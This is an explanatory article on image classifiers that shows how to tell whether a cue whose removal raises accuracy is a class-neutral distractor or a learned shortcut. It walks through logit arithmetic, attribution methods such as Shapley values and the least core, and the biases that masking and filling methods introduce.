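# How to tell a distracting cue from an exploited shortcut in an image classifier

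## What distractors and shortcuts are

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from thousands or millions of labelled pictures. The labels identify what is in each picture but not which part of it matters, so nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on. One way to find out is to erase something from the test pictures and measure the network's accuracy again.

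A cue is any identifiable part or property of an image that might influence a classifier. Removing a cue sometimes raises the classifier's accuracy, though one would expect it to fall or stay the same. Suppose a classifier sorts photos into dogs and cats, and 500 of the test photos have a small red marker in one corner. The classifier gets 390 of those right. Someone then erases the marker from all 500 and runs the classifier again, and it gets 430 right. The marker's removal effect, which is accuracy without the cue minus accuracy with it, is 8 percentage points.

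The 8-point gain is consistent with two explanations. The marker may have been a distractor that the network had never seen in training, and the red disrupted its predictions for dogs and cats about equally. Or the marker may have been a shortcut. In that case, most of the dog photos in training had the same marker, the network learned to treat it as a sign of a dog, and the test set happened to contain many marked cats. If the marker was a distractor, cropping it out solves the problem. If it was a shortcut, the network's score on marked dogs probably overstates how well it recognizes dogs, and the errors will return wherever markers and dogs don't appear together.

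In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) trained a network on eight broad categories of small photos and then on four new ones. In two of the new categories, every image had a 4-by-4-pixel magenta square in the top-left corner. On those two categories, the network scored 60.0% with the square visible and 69.5% with a black square covering it. A network trained only on the new categories went from 62.8% to 60.8%, a drop smaller than the spread between runs. Gu and Shi concluded that the magenta square was a distractor for the first network, not a shortcut. But whether the score rises or falls when a cue is removed is not enough to tell a distractor from a shortcut.

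### Logits, confidence and accuracy

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023), the probability of class $c$ for picture $x$ is

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(l_c(x))}{\sum_{y}\exp(l_y(x))}$$

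where $l_y(x)$ is the logit for class $y$. People often call this probability the model's confidence, although a model with 90% confidence need not be right nine times out of ten.

Because the denominator sums over all classes, raising one class's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. In a made-up example, a photo of a cat gets a cat logit of 2.0 and a dog logit of 1.0, so softmax gives the cat 73%. Adding a marker to the photo raises the cat logit by 0.5, to 2.5, and the dog logit by 2.0, to 3.0. The cat's probability drops to 38%, and the predicted label changes to dog. Anyone who looked only at the cat logit would conclude that the marker helps the cat class. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the general rule that a small proportional increase in a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average change across classes, with each class weighted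 by its current probability.

Accuracy is a coarser measure because it only counts correct labels. If the marker had lowered the cat logit from 4.0 to 3.0 while the dog logit stayed at 1.0, confidence would have dropped from 95% to 88%, but accuracy would not have changed. So a cue can influence the classifier even when its removal effect is zero, and a large removal effect can come from small logit changes on photos where the top two logits were already close.

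Many experiments work on pieces of a picture. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) divided 224-by-224-pixel pictures into an 8-by-8 grid of square patches, covered some with a fixed filler and recorded the logit for one class. The effect of a marker is the logit with its patches showing minus the logit with them covered, with the rest of the picture unchanged.

### How a cue comes to predict a label

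A red marker helps a classifier predict the class only if it appears more often with some classes than others in the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 dog photos and 1,000 cat photos, and the marker appears in 900 of the dog photos and 100 of the cat photos. A photo picked at random has a 50% chance of showing a dog. That chance rises to 90% if the photo has a marker and falls to 10% if it doesn't, so a missing marker is evidence for a cat. Using the marker lowers the training error, so the classifier tends to learn to use it.

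*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment that measured both effects. The experiment put a small patch on a growing share of the dog images in a training set, then tested the network on ships with the patch and dogs without it. As the share of patched training images grew, accuracy fell on both test groups.

Such correlations can come from the world or from how someone collected the data. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give the example of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear more often on water, so the link between background and label holds outside the dataset. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of sampling. The red marker would most likely be the same kind of accident.

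Whether a network uses a cue depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it. They trained a standard ResNet-18 network on pictures containing a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape partly predicted the class. When each shape's colour indicated the correct class 90% of the time, the network relied more on the circle the larger it was. With the circle four times as available as the square, the network favoured the circle even when it was less predictive. In measuring the network's reliance on a feature, they subtracted the reliance an ideal classifier would show, because even an ideal classifier makes some use of the weaker of two correlated features.

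Availability also seems to affect the order of learning. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network on coloured handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. The network learned the colour early in training, and the digit itself became dominant only later.

### The terms

A **core feature** is a part or property of the object that defines the label, such as a cat's ears. This definition follows *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which contrasts core features with spurious ones, which tend to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as the fingers in pictures of band aids. Crowd workers reviewed 1,160 features that a network used for 232 classes of everyday objects and animals, and judged 160 of them spurious. For the class "drake", corrupting any one of the spurious features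 cut a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while corrupting any core feature cut it by less than 5%. Which features are core depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that for classifying habitats, the water in a picture of a bird is relevant and the bird is not.

A **shortcut** is a cue that does not define the label but that the model treats as evidence for a class because the two occurred together in training. The standard reference, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), instead applies the word to decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, the training pictures showed stars only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than guessing once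 position no longer indicated the label. The paper also collects cases from practice, such as a network that recognised cows by the grass and one that predicted pneumonia from a metal token that a particular hospital left on its X-rays.

*Inference Dynamics* (November 2026) still describes image classifiers as frequently exploiting regularities that are easier to learn than the intended task. Researchers also have not agreed on what to call the problem. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) find that separate communities study the same failure under different names and mostly cite their own work. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioners.) Li and colleagues count three definitions of "shortcut feature" alone: a feature that fails when conditions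 change, one with no causal link to the label, and one that breaks under tiny adversarial changes to the image. The definition above concerns the cue and the model's response to it, and does not require the model to fail. A network that relies on the red marker has a shortcut even if every marked photo it is ever given shows a dog.

**Distractor.** A distractor is a cue whose presence makes the right answer less likely on the images under examination. A leash across an animal's face could be one. If it costs right answers without favouring a particular class, it is a class-neutral distractor. Nagarajan and colleagues define a related notion on the logits. Fix a class, and let $v$ be its logit, $N$ the complete picture and $C$ the picture without the region in question. The region is a contextual distractor if

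$$v(N)-v(C)\le-\gamma$$

for some $\gamma>0$, so that adding it to everything else lowers the logit by at least $\gamma$. The label need not change. They found natural regions that behave in this way: in one photo of a stove, with enough of the other patches showing to give a high stove score, uncovering the fire took the stove logit from 9.00 down to 7.80.

"Distractor" has another sense in the literature. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) splits the input of a linear model into a signal and a "distractor", the component that carries no information about the desired output. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) also uses the word for noise that obscures a signal. A well-fitted linear model can filter out such noise, which then causes no wrong answers. The noise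 would then not be a distractor under the definition above, which is the one that matters for the red marker.

A **suppressor** carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel a disturbance in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model that knows the patient's age can correct the blood pressure reading, so age improves the prediction even though it can't predict the disease alone. Lighting could have the same role in photos. Erasing a suppressor removes the correction, so accuracy would probably fall.

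An **unused cue** predicts the label in the training data but doesn't affect the model's output. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, allows for such cues by treating the attributes a model exploits as a subset of those that correlate with the label. For example, a photographer's signature is an unused cue if it appeared only on cat photos in the training data and the network gives the same output with or without it.

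A model **relies** on a cue if its output depends on the cue, which can be shown by changing the cue. A heat map that highlights the cue, or evidence that the network encodes it, is not enough. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a direct test on 9,000 images of things other than cars. Adding a marker that the network had learned to associate with cars changed 33.5% of its predicted labels, compared with 1.2% for a matching network trained on clean data. These figures include changes to any class, so they show that the network relies on the marker but not whether the marker moves predictions toward "car".

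A model **avoids** a cue when the cue does not push its output toward a class, either because the model ignores the cue or because it detects and discounts it. Some avoidance is desirable. For example, a classifier should give the same answer when a dog moves to the left of the picture, and Geirhos and colleagues cite this kind of insensitivity as beneficial.

### Why one cue can be both

"Distractor" describes how a cue affects accuracy on a given set of images, while "shortcut" describes why the model responds to the cue. Suppose the dog-and-cat network has learned to associate the marker with dogs (the numbers are again invented). It classifies 60 of 100 marked cats correctly, and 85 once the marker is removed. It classifies 98 of 100 marked dogs correctly, and 90 without the marker. The marker is a distractor on the cats and helps on the dogs, but the network is using the same shortcut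 in both cases. Nagarajan and colleagues make this point about logits, noting that a feature that became associated with one class in training can support that class and be a contextual distractor for another, as a red marker was for cats in their experiment.

A cue can also have only one of these properties. The leash is a distractor that isn't associated with any class. If all the marked test photos show dogs, the marker is a shortcut but not a distractor. This is common because, as Delzer and Bender note, test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data.

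The two accuracy figures don't establish whether the magenta square was a shortcut or a distractor. Gu and Shi call the pattern they found "benign avoidance", but a network that ignored the square would have been equally accurate with and without it. This network's accuracy changed by 9.5 points when black replaced the square's sixteen pixels, so it was responding to either the magenta or the black. In training, the square had appeared on every image of two categories, so it could distinguish those two from the other two new categories but not from each other. The network may have used the square as evidence for the wrong category, or the square may simply have interfered with its use of other features.

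For the red marker, we start with the different ways that erasing a cue can raise accuracy. We then erase the marker by more than one method, in case the gain comes from the filler. Next, we split the marked photos into aligned images, where the marker appears with the class it accompanied in training, and conflicting images, where it appears with another class, and measure the effect of removal in each group. We also paste the marker onto photos that never had it, swap it for another marker, and show it without an animal, to see which class gains. If the network detects the marker but no class gains, we check whether the network is discounting it. We assess whether any remaining use is harmful last, because people disagree about what counts as harm and the answer depends on the earlier results.

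## Why accuracy can rise when a cue is removed

Accuracy can rise after a cue is erased for at least five reasons. The cue may have been clutter that made every class harder to recognise. It may have been a shortcut to a wrong class. It may have been evidence for the right class but stronger evidence for a wrong one, so that it raised the right class's logit but lowered its softmax probability. The gain can also come from the filler painted over the cue, or from chance, but these depend on how the experimenter ran the test rather than on what the network learned.

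### Clutter that favours no class

A network that has to find one object among several can make mistakes even if it has learned nothing false about the others. In *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019) built a task of this kind from handwritten digits. Each 56-by-56-pixel picture contained two or four digits, and the small one set the label, so a picture with a small 3 and a large 7 belonged to class 3. They trained a classifier together with a second network, which was trained to hide as much of the picture as possible while leaving enough for the classifier to find the label.

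The second network learned to hide everything except the area around the small digit in the vast majority of pictures. The classifier then usually reached 95% accuracy with two digits and 90% with four, although in some runs it was 10 or 20 points less accurate on new pictures than on the training pictures. Zhmoginov and colleagues give no figure for a classifier that also sees the large digits. Their experiment shows that a classifier can do well without the large digits, but not how much those digits reduce accuracy.

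The task also shows what "class-neutral" means. In any one picture, the interference probably favors a particular class, since a large 7 looks like evidence for class 7. But if the large digits vary independently of the small one, the interference favors each class about equally often over the whole set.

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) compared accuracy with and without clutter in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*. They trained small networks to recognise even digits, each shown alone, then placed other characters, called flankers, beside the digit. Accuracy fell as they added flankers or moved them closer. Most of the flankers were odd digits or letters, which the networks had never seen in training and had no label for, so those flankers can't have been shortcuts.

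Part of the cause is that these networks' pooling steps merge signals from neighbouring positions, so a nearby flanker gets mixed in with the digit. Letters in decorative fonts lowered accuracy more than odd digits did, even though they look less like the even digits. Volokitin and colleagues attributed this to the letters' many edges and larger white area (about 40% of the pixels, against 20% for the digits), which activated more of the network's filters.

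The result reversed for networks trained on digits with an odd digit, or flanker, on each side. At the spacing used in training, these networks recognised a digit better with its flankers than without them, so removing the flankers would have lowered accuracy. At twice that spacing, the flankers lowered accuracy again. The flankers were picked at random, so they gave no information about the label. Whether removing a cue raises or lowers accuracy can thus depend on the images the network was trained on, even when the cue predicts nothing.

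Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, objected that the 2017 networks were too small to be representative. They trained larger ones, including the 121-layer DenseNet-121, on eight letters shown alone. The networks identified isolated letters almost perfectly but did worse when other letters were nearby. Accuracy improved only mildly with distance, and some combinations gave odd results, such as lower accuracy at a wide spacing than at a narrow one. Most of these odd results came from the letters S and H, which had not appeared in training. A red marker that a network has never seen might have similarly unpredictable effects, causing many errors in one corner of the photo and few in another.

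Clutter is harder to isolate in ordinary photos. ImageNet-A is a collection of photos that ResNet-50, a standard network, almost always misclassifies. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that enlarging each photo and cropping to its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the collection from 0.09% to 14.58%. This removes some of the surroundings, but it also makes the object bigger. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) also found large gains from removing the background, and lists three reasons the original photos are hard: other objects that resemble some class, backgrounds that rarely appear in the training data, and objects that occupy only a tiny part of the picture. Only the first is clutter in the sense of the digit experiments. An unusual background could be clutter or a shortcut, depending on whether the network had learned to associate it with another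 class.

The amount of clutter does not predict how much accuracy rises when it is removed. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, and greyed out distracting objects a few at a time. Accuracy generally rose, but the gain per object differed widely between images, and between two settings for the same image. Greying out the surroundings also makes what remains stand out more, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the removed objects.

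### A shortcut to another class

Removing a cue can also raise accuracy when the network uses that cue as a shortcut. If the network treats the red marker as a sign of a dog, it mistakes some cats with the marker for dogs, and erasing the marker corrects those errors.

The definition of a contextual distractor, given earlier, makes this measurable on a single picture. A cue is a contextual distractor for a class if

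$$v(N)-v(C)\le-\gamma .$$

Here $v$ is the logit of that class, $N$ is the complete picture, $C$ is the picture with the cue covered, and $\gamma$ is a positive threshold. With $\gamma=0.5$, a marker qualifies if it lowers the cat logit from 4.0 to 3.0, but not if it lowers it only to 3.8.

The same subtraction works for an incomplete picture. Let $D$ be the patches that contain the cue and $T$ any selection of the others, and write $v(S)$ for the logit when only the patches in $S$ are showing. Then

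$$\Delta_D(T)=v(T\cup D)-v(T)$$

is the effect of uncovering the cue when only $T$ is showing. Nagarajan and colleagues call $T$ the context. A context is weak if the class has a low logit without the cue, and strong if it has a high one.

In an experiment published in October 2026, researchers created a shortcut by adding a red marker to every dog photo, 30% of the cat photos and none of the bird photos. They then trained a ResNet-50 to tell the three animals apart. If the classes were equally large, 77% of the marked photos showed dogs and 23% showed cats. After training, the researchers took marked cat photos that the network classified correctly, covered random selections of patches, and measured the cat logit with and without the marker.

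On average, the marker raised the cat logit by 0.351 in the weakest fifth of contexts and lowered it by 0.373 in the strongest fifth. In a second network of a different design, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the changes were +0.917 and −1.331. The marker may have helped in weak contexts because no bird had one. When little of the animal shows, the marker rules out a bird, which favours a cat as well as a dog. Once the cat is plainly visible, a bird is already ruled out, leaving only the marker's association with dogs.

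These averages come from 100 photos per network that Nagarajan and colleagues selected because the effect changed sign in this way, so they can't show how often that happens. Their companion paper, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026), used 100 correctly classified cat photos with the marker, which were not selected by the direction of its effect. Uncovering the marker when the rest of the picture was already visible lowered the cat logit in 74 of them.

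The network classified all of these cats correctly with the marker showing, so covering the marker could not have raised accuracy on them, however much it raised the cat logit. Accuracy can rise only if the set includes cats that the network misclassified because of the marker. The experiment also measured only the cat logit. Given the design, the marker probably favors "dog", but a lower cat logit doesn't prove that the dog logit went up.

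Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in unaltered photos. One example is the stove described earlier, whose logit fell when they uncovered the fire. In a photo of a flagpole, uncovering the American flag lowered the flagpole logit from 9.87 to 7.05. Some other patches were still covered in both cases, so these are not the logits for the complete photos.

A cue can raise a class's score in some images and lower it in others. When there was little other evidence for the right class, the fire raised the stove logit and the flag raised the flagpole logit. Once the stove or the pole was visible, the same cue lowered that logit, so neither cue was simply a shortcut to a wrong class.

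They analysed 354 such regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. They started from image features that at least three of five human reviewers had judged not to be part of the main object. They kept a region only if its average effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones, with the expected sign in at least 60% of the contexts in each group. Because they selected the regions for this sign reversal, the counts don't show how common contextual distractors are.

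### How averaging can hide the harm

Someone who doesn't know which part of a picture harms the classification might use an attribution method, which scores each patch by its contribution to the output. The most widely used scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are patches, and the winnings are the picture's logit minus the logit of a fully covered picture.

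A Shapley value is an average over contexts. Suppose the marker counts as one player and there are $m$ other patches. Let $r_j$ be the average effect of uncovering the marker when $j$ of those patches are showing. Then the marker's Shapley value is

$$\phi_D=\frac{1}{m+1}\left(r_0+r_1+\dots+r_m\right).$$

Only the last term, $r_m=v(N)-v(C)$, concerns the complete picture. If the marker covers 4 of 64 patches, that term has a weight of 1/61 in the average. As an invented example, suppose the marker's effect falls steadily from +1.0 when nothing else is showing to −0.5 in the complete picture. Its Shapley value is then +0.25, so a heat map would colour it as support for the class.

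Kera and colleagues give a small example. A picture has four useful parts, worth 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, and two distractors worth 5 points each. It gets a 60-point bonus if all four useful parts are present and neither distractor is. The complete picture scores 50 points, and removing both distractors raises the score to 100.

A distractor's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, taken over all orders of adding the six parts. Adding it always contributes 5 points. It also removes the 60-point bonus if it is added after all four useful parts and before the other distractor, which happens in 1 of every 30 orders. Its Shapley value is therefore $5-60/30=3$ points, so both distractors have positive values although together they halve the score.

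In the same example, the harm the distractors do shows up only when both are removed together. Erasing just one lowers the score from 50 to 45, because its 5 points are lost and the other distractor still blocks the bonus.

The least core is a different way of dividing the points. Every division must hand out exactly the score of the complete picture. For each subset of parts, compare what the subset would score alone with the credit its members receive, and call the difference its shortfall. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. With $x(S)$ for the total credit of the parts in $S$, the problem is

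$$\min_{x,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad x(N)=v(N),\qquad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every subset } S.$$

In the example, if the two distractors get a combined credit of $-t$, the useful parts share $50+t$. The useful parts would score 100 alone, so their shortfall is $50-t$. The distractors would score 10 alone, so their shortfall is $10+t$. The larger shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, at $t=20$, and an even split then gives each distractor −10. But the least core doesn't require an even split. A standard solver returned +5 for one distractor and −25 for the other, and choosing among the solutions requires a further rule.

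The least core is sensitive to harm in the complete picture because the picture without the cue is one of the subsets. Write $\varepsilon^*$ for the smallest achievable value of the largest shortfall. The condition for $C$ then implies

$$x(D)\le v(N)-v(C)+\varepsilon^*,$$

so the cue's credit can't exceed its effect on the complete picture by more than $\varepsilon^*$. The credit must be negative if the harm is larger than $\varepsilon^*$. If the harm is smaller, the credit may still be positive.

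Nagarajan and colleagues measured both scores, in logit units:

| Regions | Network | Shapley | Least core | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red marker, average per patch | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.179 |
| Red marker, average per patch | ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | −0.221 | 0.639 |
| Natural distractors, total per region | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 | 1.076 |
| Natural distractors, total per region | ViT-B/16 | 2.177 | 1.645 | 0.532 |
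| Comparison regions, total per region | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 | −0.224 |
| Comparison regions, total per region | ViT-B/16 | 1.810 | 1.959 | −0.149 |

The comparison regions were randomly placed areas that affected the logit but whose effect did not reverse. Shapley values were higher than least-core scores for more than 80% of the natural distractors in both networks, and lower on average for the comparison regions. The difference between the two scores therefore seems related to the reversal and not just to a region's importance. In a further test that supports this, giving more weight to nearly complete pictures in the average lowered the marker's excess credit in ResNet-50 from 0.457 to −0.145.

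The least core still gave the natural distractors positive credit on average, so a region with a positive score may still be a distractor. On 100 unselected cat images, Kera and colleagues found that the marker's average credit was +0.294 with Shapley values and about −0.26 with the least core. Among the 74 images where the marker lowered the logit, the least core gave it negative credit in 77%, a clear improvement over 38% with Shapley values, but still missed almost a quarter of the harmful cases.

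Computing the least core is also slow, because there is one condition for every subset of patches. Kera and colleagues timed exact solutions on artificial problems, which took about half a second with 16 players, 13 seconds with 20 and more than five minutes with 24. The marker photos had 64 patches, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$ subsets, so the researchers used 6,400 random subsets, each showing about half of the patches, plus the empty and the complete picture. A random sample of that size will almost certainly miss the subset that matters most here, the complete picture without the marker. The inequality above then no longer applies to the computed scores, which may be one reason for the missed cases. In the artificial problems, using a tenth of the subsets lowered a score for identifying harmful players from a perfect 1.00 to 0.88, while the score for useful players stayed at 0.98.

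Running the network with the red marker showing and again with it covered gives $v(N)-v(C)$ directly, so a cue that is already known doesn't require the least core. The least core is more useful for finding candidate cues when nobody knows what to cover.

### A cue that supports the right class too weakly

A cue can also raise the logit of the right class and still make the network less confident in it. In the made-up cat photo from earlier, the logits were 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", which gave a confidence of 73% in "cat". If a cue adds 0.5 to the cat logit and 1.2 to the dog logit, they become 2.5 and 2.2, and the confidence falls to 57%. Removing the cue would then raise it by 16 points.

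Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a cue a weak positive contributor. Let $y$ be the right class, and let $\xi_k$ be the amount that the cue adds to the logit of class $k$. The cue is a weak positive contributor to $y$ if

$$1<e^{\xi_y}<\sum_{k\ne y}q_k\,e^{\xi_k},$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ without the cue, divided by the total probability of all the wrong classes. The first inequality says that the cue raises the right logit. The second says that it raises the wrong ones more, on a weighted average. Their theorem is that every such cue lowers the confidence in $y$.

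The rule follows from the definition of softmax, which gives each class a share proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. Adding $\xi_k$ to a logit multiplies that quantity by $e^{\xi_k}$, so the share of $y$ falls exactly when its multiplier is smaller than the combined multiplier of the other classes. In the example, the cat's multiplier is $e^{0.5}=1.65$ and the dog's is $e^{1.2}=3.32$. This rule covers removing a cue entirely, while the earlier rule from *ECSEL* covers small changes to a feature.

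With more than two classes, the class that gains most from a cue need not be the closest rival. If the example also had a "bird" class with a logit of −1.0, a cue that added 0.5 to "cat", nothing to "dog" and 2.0 to "bird" would lower the classifier's confidence in "cat" from 71% to 69%, even though it widened the lead of "cat" over "dog".

The theorem is about confidence rather than accuracy. In the two-class example, the cat logit is higher than the dog logit with or without the cue, so removing the cue doesn't change the predicted label. Removing it would correct an error only if the cue added more than 1.5 to the dog logit and so put the dog ahead, as the marker did in the earlier example.

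A weak positive contributor may be part of the object itself. Fur is evidence for a cat, but if a network associates a certain kind of fur more with dogs, covering some of it could make the network more confident that the animal is a cat. Cai and colleagues show examples with handwritten digits, where pixels that counted against a 7 form a 1, and pixels that counted against a 9 form a 4. In one experiment, they removed 90% of the pixels from every picture, starting with those that most supported the answer according to a standard scoring method, and trained a new network on the rest. It reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% when they removed pixels at random. They attribute this to the pixels with negative scores, which remain after the removal and still carry a good deal of information about the label. The pattern of removed pixels may also have revealed some information about the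 label.

The theorem assumes that a cue can be completely absent. Cai and colleagues state this assumption openly because a network needs a value for every pixel, so any real edit has to put something where the cue was.

### What the gain establishes

In the dog-and-cat example, erasing the marker increased the number of correct answers by 40. If the edit was clean and the difference is too large to be chance, the marker lowered overall accuracy on these photos. It might still have helped on some of them, since a net gain of 40 could combine 60 corrected answers with 20 new errors. With a different mix of dogs and cats, erasing the marker might reduce accuracy.

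Clutter, a shortcut to "dog" and shared evidence that favours dogs could each produce those 40 extra right answers, so the gain alone doesn't identify the cause. The errors on the cats don't help much either, because with two classes every misclassified cat is labelled "dog". Adding a third class, "bird", would help distinguish clutter from a dog shortcut, since clutter should cause some of the cats to be labelled "bird" and a dog shortcut should cause few such errors.

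A rise in accuracy after a cue is removed is not evidence that the network is free of shortcuts. In the red-marker experiment, the training data strongly favored learning a shortcut, since all the dogs had the marker and none of the birds did. Covering the marker still raised the cat logit for 74 out of 100 cats.

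## Removing a cue without introducing another

Erasing the red marker means putting something in its place. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, distinguish three changes that a mask makes at once: it removes content, adds a filler colour, and adds a shape through its outline. The experimenter wants to measure only the effect of removing content. An error caused by the filler or the outline is called missingness bias.

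With two classes, this bias can look exactly like the removal of a shortcut. Suppose the marker has no effect on the dog-and-cat network, but a black square pushes the output toward "cat". If most of the marked test photos show cats, painting the marker black will raise accuracy, and it will seem that the network had been mistaking the marker for a sign of a dog.

### What masks do to a classifier

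The term comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out random patches of a flatworm photo, and ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle". Blacking out two other random sets of patches produced the labels "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". With the same patches missing, a vision transformer kept the label "flatworm" in all but one case, where it output "sea slug".

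Their main experiment used 10,000 photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They divided each photo into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed patches in random order, most relevant first, or least relevant first, using a heat map to judge relevance. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for ViT-S, a small vision transformer.

With half of the patches blacked out, ResNet-50's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's labels stayed spread over all the classes. ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, which the loss of content can hardly explain. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new labels were unrelated to the object.

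This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with patches blacked out. It was still much less biased than ResNet-50, so part of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. Leaving the patches out instead reduced the bias further.

In a test closer to removing a real cue, they also removed the people from 21,634 photos and checked whether the networks still detected the same other objects. ResNet-50's list of objects changed more than the transformer's. Some of those changes may have been legitimate, since a person holding an object is evidence for what it is.

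Transformers are not immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant patches, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the network predicts each class with and without masks:

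$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of complete pictures that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. Suppose a network labels half of the complete scans "tumor" but a fifth of the masked ones. The bias is then $0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)+0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)=0.19$. If masking changed as many labels from "tumor" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumor", the bias would be zero, so a low value doesn't mean that individual labels are reliable.

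Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the network unchanged. It replaces the logits $z$ of a masked picture with $Wz+b$, where $W$ and $b$ are fitted so that the corrected label matches the label of the complete picture as often as possible. This often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining the network on masked pictures. However, the fit treats every change of label as an error, so when the correction is used to test a cue, it may also remove some of the real effect of losing content.

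### Filling the hole

Filling the removed area with a constant colour is the simplest method and easy to repeat exactly, but no colour is neutral. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 often labelled prairie grouse as "black grouse" when the masks were black. Jain and colleagues tried the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black.

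The mask's outline can also reveal the object, as when a mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses is itself shaped like sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on photos that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They masked the labelled object along its outline, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area but no longer has the object's shape, and it usually exposes part of the object, so accuracy should rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy rose much less with black or grey masks than with a method that hides the outline, apparently because the network had been recognising these objects by their silhouettes before the masks were rearranged.

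A black square painted over a square red marker has the same problem. If the network learned to associate a square in that corner with dogs, the black square still provides that cue. A larger mask with a different outline would avoid this, but it would hide more of the photo, and a plain rectangle may resemble a class such as "crate".

Blurring changes the picture less abruptly, but it removes only fine detail. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in photos they had blurred completely, and blurring reduced ResNet-50's bias without eliminating it. A blurred red marker is still red, so a network that relies on its colour can keep using it. If the output doesn't change after blurring or adding noise, the network may still depend on the cue.

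Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed area with plausible content, ideally without leaving a flat patch or a visible edge. But the most plausible content may be the part that was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog whose snout has been masked, where the model may paint a new snout. An inpainting model trained on marked dog photos could restore the marker for the same reason. It could also fill the corner with grass or fur that favours one of the classes, so someone should check the edited photos before running the classifier.

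Another option is to copy the same corner from an unmarked photo. The pixels are real and the experimenter knows where they came from, but they add their own content and often leave a visible seam. If all the donor photos show dogs, the copied corners may contain backgrounds typical of dog photos. Drawing donors equally from both classes and averaging the classifier's output over many donors reduces this problem. If someone added the marker digitally and kept the originals, restoring the original pixels is better than any of these methods.

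### Leaving the hole empty

A vision transformer doesn't need a filler. It converts each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so an experimenter can delete the tokens for the patches that contain the marker and run the network on the rest.

The deletion works only in whole patches. Removing a 10-by-10-pixel marker that straddles four patches means deleting all 1,024 of their pixels. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still respond to the location of the gap. A network trained on complete images also hasn't learned to handle incomplete ones. Built-in support for missing inputs doesn't always help. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a decision-tree program that accepts blank entries, was more biased on two medical datasets when missing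 values were left blank than when they were replaced with averages.

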